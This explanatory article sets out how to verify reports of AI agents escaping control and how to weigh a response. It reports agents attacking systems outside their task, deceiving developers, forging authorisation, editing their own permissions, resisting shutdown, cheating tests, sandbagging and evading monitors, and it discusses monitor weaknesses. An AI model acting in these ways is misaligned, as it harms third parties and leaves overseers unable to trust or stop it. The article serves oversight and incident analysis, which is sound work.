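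Incidents can also take months to appear in the database. Yue's agent deleted her emails in February, but the entry dates from May at the earliest. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors happened to research. This batch includes a large group from Kosovo because he worked backwards through the local press there.

The OECD's monitor is broader. Its software collects news articles and groups them by event, and AI also writes the explanation of why each event is included. The monitor listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in July 2026. It classifies a 5 per cent staff cut at Barclays as an AI incident, with the explanation that the bank was using more AI and people lost jobs. Including such events may be reasonable in a monitor of social harm, but it makes the total useless for counting agents that exceed their limits.

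The OECD recorded the Observatory's July count of over 300 cases as a single incident. It also recorded the study's 698 cases as one incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Adding up OECD entries therefore gives two incidents for about a thousand cases in the underlying research.

The July entry also shows why control incidents fit these databases poorly. Its fields include the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task. The software selected "public interest" and "psychological" harm, and listed the tasks as chatbots and content generation. Its explanation mentions "injury to persons via cyberattacks", although the summary above it describes no injury. No field records what the operator had told the system to do, which limit it crossed or whether anyone could still stop it.

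Researchers at MIT use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into standard categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers to learn whether the automatic labels are consistent enough to use. Better labels would help, but they cannot add facts that the original press story left out. MIT also rates incidents by severity of harm, so an agent that leaves its sandbox but damages nothing scores low. Around half of the reported incidents concern systems that generate images, voices or video, so a rise in the total may reflect deepfakes more than agents.

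### Two famous stories that were wrong

In June 2017, Facebook's researchers published an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. They first trained the bots on human conversations, then let them practise against each other with a reward for getting a good deal. The reward did not encourage normal English, and the bots drifted into repetitive phrases such as "to me to me to me". The researchers changed the training to keep the language readable, since they wanted bots that could negotiate with people.

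That July, Fast Company discussed the drift in an article with a headline about AI inventing languages that humans can't understand. By the end of the month, other outlets were reporting, some with a suggestion of panic, that Facebook had shut down its AI after it created a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The strange dialogue was real, and the paper had described it openly, but there was no emergency because the bots had not crossed any limit or resisted anything.

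Even less evidence supported the drone story. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary quoted him describing a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator withheld permission to fire. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. News outlets repeated the story at the start of June, and some readers thought a real person had died.

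The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke", and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added his correction to its summary. So no drone had killed its operator, even in a simulation. The Air Force's denial alone would have been weak evidence, since it had an interest in denying the claim, but Hamilton was the only source for the claim and he withdrew it.

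Journalists covering the Facebook story could have checked the headline against a public paper. The drone story had no paper, date or named system to check, which was a reason to doubt it. Reports of accurate research can also get details wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gives the Observatory's sample as "over 18,000" transcripts, about a tenth of the real number.

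### When the AI is the only witness

Some claims depend on an AI system's own account of what it did. This is weak evidence, because a language model writes replies that fit the conversation, and a confession is a natural reply to an angry accusation. Several examples in *Scheming in the wild* have this problem. One user accused an agent of recommending a software design because it would keep the agent in charge of other components, and the agent agreed that it had a "control bias". Another agent said it had faked a bug fix "so you'd stop being angry". The user could check whether the fix was fake, but the only evidence for the motive is a statement from a system that had already produced false text.

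Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, told a user over several months that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits, and it supplied ticket numbers and waiting times. It had no access to any such teams. A chatbot can also make up a claim that it has escaped. When one says it has copied itself to another server, the first question is whether it had access to its own weights and a tool that could send files. An ordinary chat window normally provides neither. If the system did have such access, network and storage records would show whether the copying happened. The Observatory's scoring instructions sensibly exclude long role-play about an AI "breaking free".

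An AI's denials deserve no more trust than its admissions. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. The strongest cases don't depend on what the AI says. For example, a Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself permission to change a code repository, and the file's history would normally preserve that edit.

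### Checks that a stranger can make

Someone with no access to the operator can still ask five questions about a public claim. The table applies them to four of the cases above. In the matplotlib case, the OpenClaw agent attacked the volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used code library. It was the only incident in the study to score 8, and none scored 9.

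| Check | matplotlib, 2026 | "Control bias" confession, 2026 | Facebook chatbots, 2017 | Air Force drone, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an original record? | Yes: the proposal and the agent's blog post | Only the user's post | Yes, but it describes no emergency | No |
| Does the claim name the system? | Yes, an OpenClaw agent | No | Yes | No |
| Do we know its instructions? | Yes: its owner published them | No | Yes: the reward is in the paper | No |
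| Is there an independent witness? | Yes, Shambaugh | No | None to a forced shutdown | None |
| Does it rest on the AI's own statement? | No | Yes, for the motive | No | No |

A link to a shared chat is a better original record than a screenshot, which anyone can edit, but it may leave out instructions that the user saved elsewhere. Instructions are usually the hardest item to obtain. In the matplotlib case, the agent's owner supplied them and had a reason to deny ordering the attack. A witness is independent only if that person saw the event or its effects, so ten newspapers repeating one conference speech add no evidence beyond the speech itself.

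A claim that fails these checks is unverified, but it may still be true. Hugging Face's first report of the July intrusion was correct, although the company could not identify the AI system involved or its instructions.

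## Testing whether the system could and would do it again

Besides checking the sources of a doubtful report, an overseer with access to the model can put it back into a similar situation and see what happens. Such a test can measure capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, or propensity, which is what it tends to do in given conditions. One model may be able to break into a company's network but never attempt it without instructions, while a weaker one may keep trying and failing. A report that an agent broke in uninstructed implies both capability and propensity, and each needs its own test. Testers push the model as hard as they can when measuring capability, but they have to hold back when measuring propensity, because an attack they pushed it into doesn't show what it would do by itself.

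### Could it have done it?

The main capability test for cyberattacks is a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for the model to attack. AISI describes its ranges as sequences of steps that start when an attacker first gets access to the network. Testers set a goal and record how far the model gets in each run.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has strong security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. A run succeeds if the agent gains administrative control of the research systems. AISI published its results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost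 $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not show that a model will always succeed, because one with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still achieve this about one time in twenty. The test conditions are a bigger reason for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection software but no security team to respond to an attack, and a setup mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a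 capable security team.

Other cyber tests give more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in four grades, some of which require finding a new software flaw. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the three lower grades but left most medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top grade. An overseer should therefore look for a test that resembles the reported feat rather than rely on a model's general reputation for hacking.

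A claim that a model copied itself elsewhere needs a different test. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which splits autonomous replication into four abilities: getting money and computing power, copying the weights out, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. All the models tested struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. These scores are too old to be a good guide to current models, but an overseer can still ask which of the four abilities a reported escape would have needed.

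RepliBench counts the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts scores 65 per cent. This measure is reasonable if one success is enough to cause harm, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is. Scores for separate abilities also overstate the chance of a complete escape. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the four stages, independently of the others, it would complete all four in only about 6 per cent of attempts. In December 2025, AISI reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

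A model may also pass a test by cheating and get credit for a skill it does not have. AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal through actions that are outside the test's scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's cyber test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Testers can't find out just by asking, because the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and AISI adds that they often did not mention it in their chain of thought either. For someone investigating a reported escape, though, the cheating may be more informative than the score, because an agent that exploits the test's own software has done a small version of what the escape report alleges.

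Failures can mislead in the same way. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes which tasks it can solve, so a failed run may only mean that the limit was too low. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Failing a test proves little. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet one of its agents ran code on a real Hugging Face server in July 2026. The agents in that intrusion had access to leaked credentials and to discoveries that hundreds of others had posted. An overseer who used Zero Energy to rule Sol out would have been wrong. Passing a test makes the report plausible because it shows that the system was skilled enough, but another model with the same skill or a competent human intruder could also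 have done it.

### Re-running the incident safely

To test propensity, investigators rebuild the reported situation. They need the same version of the model, the same instructions and tools, and a similar amount of time and computing power. Every outside system the agent can reach must be simulated, because otherwise the agent would cause a second incident if it repeated the behavior.

Test results can differ greatly between versions of a model. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise, modelled on its own incidents and AISI's, that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious program, in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Someone who tested only the model on sale after the incident would have badly underestimated how likely the model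 that caused it was to act harmfully. Outsiders often cannot test the original model, as METR found when OpenAI had already deactivated the main model from the Hugging Face intrusion.

The simulated tools also affect the result. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government bodies from several countries in which the agents' tools only imitated actions such as sending money. This made the tests less realistic but prevented unexpected effects in the real world. For some tasks, a language model originally made up the tools' replies, but these varied from run to run, so the team replaced them with fixed ones. In a re-run, such variation makes it harder to tell whether the agent changed course because of a new instruction or a different reply. However, nobody can write fixed replies in advance for an agent that may take thousands of actions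 on an unexpected route. When Anthropic replayed real transcripts, it had a Claude model simulate the replies.

Investigators should first repeat the original conditions until they know how often the behaviour occurs. They can then change one condition at a time. For AISI's July incident, for example, they could add the missing rules on internet use and deception, or change the instructions that made the task look impossible.

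| One change to the original set-up | If the behaviour stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the action explicitly | The instructions probably left a gap | The agent disregards a limit that it was given |
| Make the task possible, or let the agent quit | Being stuck probably contributed | An impossible task is not a sufficient explanation |
| State that the outside systems are real | A mistaken belief probably contributed | The agent does not accept the statement, or acts regardless |
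| Switch the safeguards on | The product may be safe even if the model's tendency is unchanged | The safeguards do not cover this behaviour |

Anthropic's work on Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, shows why researchers should test one change at a time. Researchers replayed the transcript from a point during the attack, and the model acted against the company's site in about 69 per cent of the replays. When they added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the figure was 67 per cent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and in most of those replays the model only read from the site. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it had permission and hardly at all on further evidence that the company was real,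 which it had already accepted. If researchers had added the registration record and the prohibition together, they could not have told which one changed the model's behaviour.

Testing with the safeguards on shows more about the product than about the model. Anthropic ran the filters that normally block hacking on transcripts of three of its incidents, and each filter flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's turns in every transcript. Since a single flag is enough to end a session, a customer probably could not have reproduced the attacks. But the filters offer no protection when a developer switches them off to run a test.

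### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published tests of this kind, which examined whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off would attack simulated organisations that were not part of its task. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the simulation had no internet connection and that the agent received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

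Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Like Mythos 5 in AISI's July incident, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

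The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with a test of 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol. These intervals do not overlap, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce the difference between the models, but the exact rates would be quite uncertain.

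AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so vague instructions cannot fully explain the attacks.

The 29.2 per cent is also harder to interpret because Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The result therefore partly measures what Astra does when the person in charge doesn't clearly grant or refuse permission. This is useful to know because busy people do give such answers, but further runs in which the reply was "no" would show whether Astra accepts a refusal.

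OpenAI's own tests seem to point the other way. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it found about half as many cases of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved and left out independent findings that undercut this, although the system card described such findings.

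Both can be right, because the tests measure different situations. An ordinary coding task rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI gave it a difficult hacking task with tempting targets nearby. Anthropic's models also behaved differently depending on the setting. Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 27 per cent of the simulated hacking exercises but tried to leave its sandbox in 70 per cent of a set of software and data tasks that it could not otherwise finish. For Mythos 5.1 the figures were 33 per cent and zero. A model therefore has no single rate of misbehaviour. AISI's figure is the better comparison for a report about an agent stuck on a hacking test, and OpenAI's is better for one about an office coding assistant, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

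### Experiments on resisting shutdown

The best-known experiments on propensity test whether models avoid being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a US nonprofit, gave models a series of simple maths problems in a computing environment. Partway through, a notice warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could access the program that would carry out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked it to allow itself to be shut down, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100.

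Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear, a simpler explanation than the survival instinct many readers had inferred. The models had been told to finish the problems and, in some runs, to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers re-ran the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the resistance disappeared. The same wording eliminated it in o3 and o4-mini.

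This reply is strong because changing only the instructions removed the effect. The drop from 79 to 7 in Palisade's own runs also supports it, because the wording should have less effect on a model determined to survive. But Palisade then ran a much larger study, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and published the final version in 2026. Clearer instructions generally reduced the resistance, but some models still interfered after an explicit instruction not to, one of them in up to 97 per cent of trials. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

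Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original effect, but not the behaviour of every model. The remaining resistance is not good evidence of a wish to survive, since the models always had unfinished work that a shutdown would have interrupted. The final version of the study attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. An overseer who receives a report that an agent "refused to be turned off" should find out what the agent was trying to finish and whether anyone had told it that stopping was more important.

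### How many runs are enough

AISI's July incident illustrates the arithmetic well because all the runs have been counted. Agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. If every run had the same chance of misbehaviour, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

Suppose that an investigator repeats the test and sees nothing. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* independent runs is

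(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 8.2 per cent, the chance that all 20 runs are clean is about 18 per cent. An investigator who saw that result might wrongly conclude that the behaviour had gone away or had never existed.

If none of *n* runs produces an event, setting the same formula equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the true rate. After zero events in 122 runs, the true rate could therefore still be about 2.5 per cent, or one run in 40. A company that then starts 10,000 similar runs could see about 250 incidents.

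The runs were not alike, although all of this assumes they were. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent (interval about 11 to 35 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent (interval about 0.5 to 15 per cent). The other five models had no events in 44 runs between them. A laboratory that ran a different mix of models would therefore get a different figure from the pooled 8.2 per cent. The clean result for the five is also weak evidence about any one of them. If they had about nine runs each, a model that misbehaved 28 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of nine clean runs.

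| True rate | Where a rate like this occurred | Chance that 20 runs show nothing | Runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Mythos 5 in AISI's July tests | 1% | 13 |
| 8.2% | All seven models in those tests | 18% | 36 |
| 6.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's later simulation | 27% | 47 |
| 2.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol in the July tests | 56% | 104 |
| 1% | Illustration only | 82% | 299 |

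Even these figures are a little optimistic. The July runs were not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.

Finding out whether a change helped takes more runs than seeing the behaviour once. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the behaviour's rate from 20 to 5 per cent, an investigator needs about 75 runs with the change and 75 without it. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, testing a single change costs about $25,000. A large developer can afford this, but an outside group that wants to test five or six explanations may have to choose between them.

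### Testing the limits and alarms

An operator may answer a report by saying that the agent could not have left its environment, or that an alarm would have gone off. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, can check both claims.

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two weaknesses that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses impossible to exploit. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Each barrier may have looked sound when tested alone, so an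 operator who says a reported escape was impossible should be able to say whether anyone has tested the barriers together.

The simplest way to test an alarm is to replay a known incident and see what it flags. Anthropic's transcript monitor, which had accepted the Mythos 5 agent's claim that everything was simulated, flagged only about 1 per cent of that agent's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. An alarm that works on one incident may also be nearly useless on another. A different filter, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66 per cent of the Mythos 5 agent's actions but only 7 per cent of those by the internal research model.

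A replay is also an easy test for a monitor, because the agent in the transcript was not trying to avoid that particular monitor. OpenAI ran a harder test by instructing Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being noticed, and found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. This is evidence only of capability, since OpenAI had asked for the evasion, but it weakens any argument that an incident cannot have happened because no monitor raised an alarm.

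Red-teaming has the same limits as a capability test. If the team gets through, it disproves the operator's claim that a breach was impossible, but it doesn't show that the agent took the same route, or any route. A team that fails may have needed more time. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined up to December 2025, although the time they needed to find a method that worked across a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours.

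### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. People usually worry that it will behave better than it otherwise would. In simulated incidents it may instead behave worse, because it has inferred that nobody can get hurt.

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise has this problem. In 76 per cent of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it described the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The exercise involved no real people or systems. The 82 per cent rate may therefore overstate what Mythos 5 would do if it believed the harm was real. But it said much the same during the real incident, when it was wrong. An agent that attacks whenever it can persuade itself that the target is fake is dangerous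 even if it would never knowingly harm anyone. Anthropic also used an automated tester that tried to draw out bad behaviour, which is another reason to trust the comparison between models more than the rates.

It is hard to hide from a model that it is being tested. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an OpenClaw agent in one of the institute's sandboxes identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research, even though AISI had taken precautions against this.

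One remedy is to make the simulation more convincing. AISI built a tool for this on top of Petri, an open-source program for testing models' behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. But two of the Claude models often refused to take part in some of the research, so some runs may have ended before sabotage could occur. Souly and colleagues also measured whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, because finding no sabotage is less reassuring if they could.

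Investigators can also compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it does not, or add clues that it is or isn't being tested and see whether the rate of misbehaviour changes. This works only to the extent that the model writes down what it has noticed. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. If Astra doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one than it would be for Sol.

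Even a model that does not detect the test may behave differently because the simulation leaves out something important. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face intrusion, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of its current models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the idea that such training contributes to the behaviour. The lack of attacks by current models does not cast doubt on the original event, which involved OpenAI's models and about 1,200 agents exchanging messages over several days.

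A test can also miss the behaviour because it is too short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment before wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that long runs on connected systems were hard to test in so short a period. If an agent reportedly misbehaved on its third day of work, twenty clean runs of an hour each are weak evidence against the report.

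## Weighing a report when the evidence is incomplete

An overseer rarely has every kind of evidence at once, and the first evidence to arrive may bear on only one or two of the six claims in a report. The table shows which kinds of evidence can support or refute each claim. The fifth claim appears in the table as "the event is still going on".

| Claim | Technical records | Transcript | Operator's own account | Public post | Controlled test |
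|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The event happened | Support or refute | Support or refute, if complete | Support; a denial is weak | Support, with an original record | Weak support |
| 2. An AI system did it | Support or refute | Support | Support; a denial is weak | Weak support | Weak support |
| 3. Nobody instructed it | Usually no bearing | Support or refute | Weak support | Support, if it includes the instructions | Weak support |
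| 4. It crossed a limit | Support or refute, for a technical limit | Support or refute, for a stated limit | Support or refute | Support, if it includes the instructions | No bearing |
| 5. It is still going on | Support; silence is weak | Weak support | Weak either way | Weak support | No bearing |
| 6. The operator can still stop it | Support or refute | No bearing | Weak support | No bearing | Support or refute |

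The transcript column is valid only if the entries are genuine, which is unsafe to assume because METR has found falsified ones. Public counts of incidents have no column because they aren't evidence about any particular case. At most, they help an overseer set a starting probability.

For the sixth claim, a message confirming that an agent has stopped is weaker evidence than it looks. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines a military logistics system whose main interface acknowledges a stop order while an agent to which it had delegated work keeps changing shipments through a separate service. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a better test, a stand-down drill in which an organisation orders its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have lost access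 to its systems and are inactive. An operator that ran this drill last month already has some evidence on the sixth claim when a report arrives, provided that the agents and their permissions haven't changed.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone reports that an agent has escaped and is still running, and the overseer thinks that 1 in 50 such reports is true. That is odds of 1 to 49. An outside company then produces a log that is 20 times likelier to exist if the report is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by that factor:

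1/49 × 20 = 20/49

Odds of 20 to 49 are a probability of 20/69, or 29 per cent. A second record, from a source independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 10. They rise to 200 to 49, or a probability of 80 per cent.

But suppose the second record is an alert that a cloud provider issued because the outside company had forwarded its log. The alert would then exist whether or not an agent had escaped, so its factor is 1 and the probability stays near 29 per cent. The factor for a partly dependent record falls in between. A factor of 2, for example, would raise the probability to 45 per cent.

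A report that repeats an earlier one is easy to mistake for new evidence. In September 2026, the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang told CNBC that the head of an AI laboratory, whom he didn't name, believed escaped agents had planted self-replicating code all over the internet. However many people shared the clip, the only evidence was still one unnamed person's belief. Townhall's *Andrew Yang Says AI Has ‘Polluted’ the Internet With Self-Replicating Code* (2026) calls the story "wildly untrue", but its thin evidence is that a user posted a self-replication instruction on X and saw nothing happen. This reveals little about what an agent with tools and stolen credentials would do with working code, so the rebuttal barely changes the probability that the claim is true.

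The starting figure matters as much as the records:

| Starting probability | After the first log | After an independent second record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 4% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 96% |

The right starting figure is the share of similar reports that turned out to be true, but there is no good public source for it. AISI's 10 runs in 122 is a poor substitute because it counts runs rather than reports. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also warns against treating it as a failure rate for commercial systems. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* states, without giving a source, that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. If the number is close to that, each company may soon be able to calculate how often its own alerts were right. In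 the meantime, an overseer can try a low and a high starting figure and see whether the decision changes.

### Acting before the answer is known

Suppose an uncontained escape would cause 100 units of harm and a response would prevent all of it. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, the response is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than the harm the response itself causes. A pause that causes 1 unit of harm is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 1 per cent, while a shutdown that causes 50 units is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50 per cent.

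In the example, pausing the system was worthwhile even before anyone had seen a log. Shutting it down was worthwhile at a probability of 80 per cent but not at 29. An overseer who mistook the second record for an independent one would therefore shut the system down too early, but would have been right to pause it either way.

Responders can take easy, reversible steps before verifying a report, and they often have to, because verification can be much slower than the event. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly.

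A step has to be reversible, meaning that the business can undo it later without having lost evidence. Pausing a run while keeping its memory intact meets this requirement, but wiping the machine destroys evidence.

### False alarms, partial measures and hoaxes

Suppose each pause causes 1 unit of harm and each escape averted prevents 100. If 1 report in 50 is true, pausing for every report causes 50 units of harm for every 100 it prevents. If reports become more common and only 1 in 200 is true, the same policy causes 200 units for every 100 it prevents. This calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may respond more slowly or stop reporting after dozens of pointless pauses.

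*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of escalation rules to ten incidents. Some harms, such as chatbots' effects on users' mental health, are always present, so a rule triggered by their presence is always triggered and becomes meaningless. The paper suggests responding to abnormal changes in the rate or severity of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. An operator with a constant stream of minor alerts could do the same, but a hacking test like the one OpenAI's staff let continue in June produces so many similar signals that one real escape might not change the rate.

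A smaller pause is safer. If halting only the affected run does 0.1 units of harm instead of 1, and would still avert the escape, the threshold for pausing falls to 0.1 per cent and the operator can tolerate many more false alarms. To limit the pause this way, the operator needs to know which other agents share the run's credentials or messages. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp an incident's scope could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension".

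The assumption that a response wholly averts the escape is also generous. If it works with probability *e*, costs *C* and would otherwise prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

A pause that works half the time is justified only if the report has more than a 2 per cent chance of being true, and that threshold rises to 10 per cent if the pause works only a tenth of the time.

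Even a pause that works only some of the time can raise the probability at which a shutdown becomes the better choice. At a probability of 80 per cent, a pause that works half the time leaves an expected loss of 40 and adds a loss of 1, for a total of 41. A fully effective shutdown has a loss of 50, so it is better than the pause only above 98 per cent. If the pause works just a tenth of the time, the shutdown becomes better above about 54 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold compares a shutdown with doing nothing, which is the wrong comparison when a less drastic option is available.

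An overseer can also pause the system first and watch what happens. If the reported activity continues, that is strong evidence on the fifth and sixth claims and a reason to escalate. The escape could spread during the wait, so the overseer should decide beforehand how long to watch.

Hoaxes are harder to handle because someone who knows the thresholds can forge evidence to meet them. A competitor, an extortionist or a campaigner might want a system shut down. In the invented example, suppose that a real escape produces the first log in 80 per cent of cases and an honest mistake produces it in 4 per cent, which gives the factor of 20. If one false report in five is a hoax with a forged log, the log appears in about 23 per cent of false reports. The factor then drops to about 3.4, and the probability of a real escape after seeing the log is about 7 per cent instead of 29.

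The possibility of a hoax still leaves a pause justified, but it makes a shutdown harder to justify. It is therefore sensible to require a record that the person making the report could not have written before taking any highly disruptive step. The overseer should get the log directly from the outside company, using contact details found independently of the report. A hoaxer could still cause a series of short pauses. If that happens, the overseer may have to make a quick check of this kind before pausing as well.

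Suspicion of hoaxes also gives people a reason to dismiss true reports. In AISI's July incident, a student correctly warned about malicious code, and the agent denied it and invented a second person to vouch for the code. An overseer should apply the same checks to anyone who vouches for the system as to the person who raised the alarm.

### Why the standard of proof varies

Pausing requires the least proof because a mistaken pause does little harm and can be undone. Gruetzemacher compares automatic circuit-breakers for AI with halts in stock trading and with the SCRAM, a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. All are set up in advance and act without waiting for a full diagnosis. He reserves them for accidental loss of control, and recommends deliberate, authorised escalation with continuing verification against an AI that works to undermine control. Early in a case, though, an overseer may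 not know which kind it is. The October guidance from the US agencies goes further by calling for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should therefore be ready to stop a system even when all they know is that they can no longer monitor it.

Gomez and colleagues say it makes sense to escalate before anyone has confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They cite the World Health Organization's rule that even one case of smallpox requires notification. Their framework calls for immediate escalation if a developer loses control of an AI system or if model weights are copied out of the developer's systems. The first step is still to assess whether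 AI caused the event, but the answer is graded by confidence and need not be certain.

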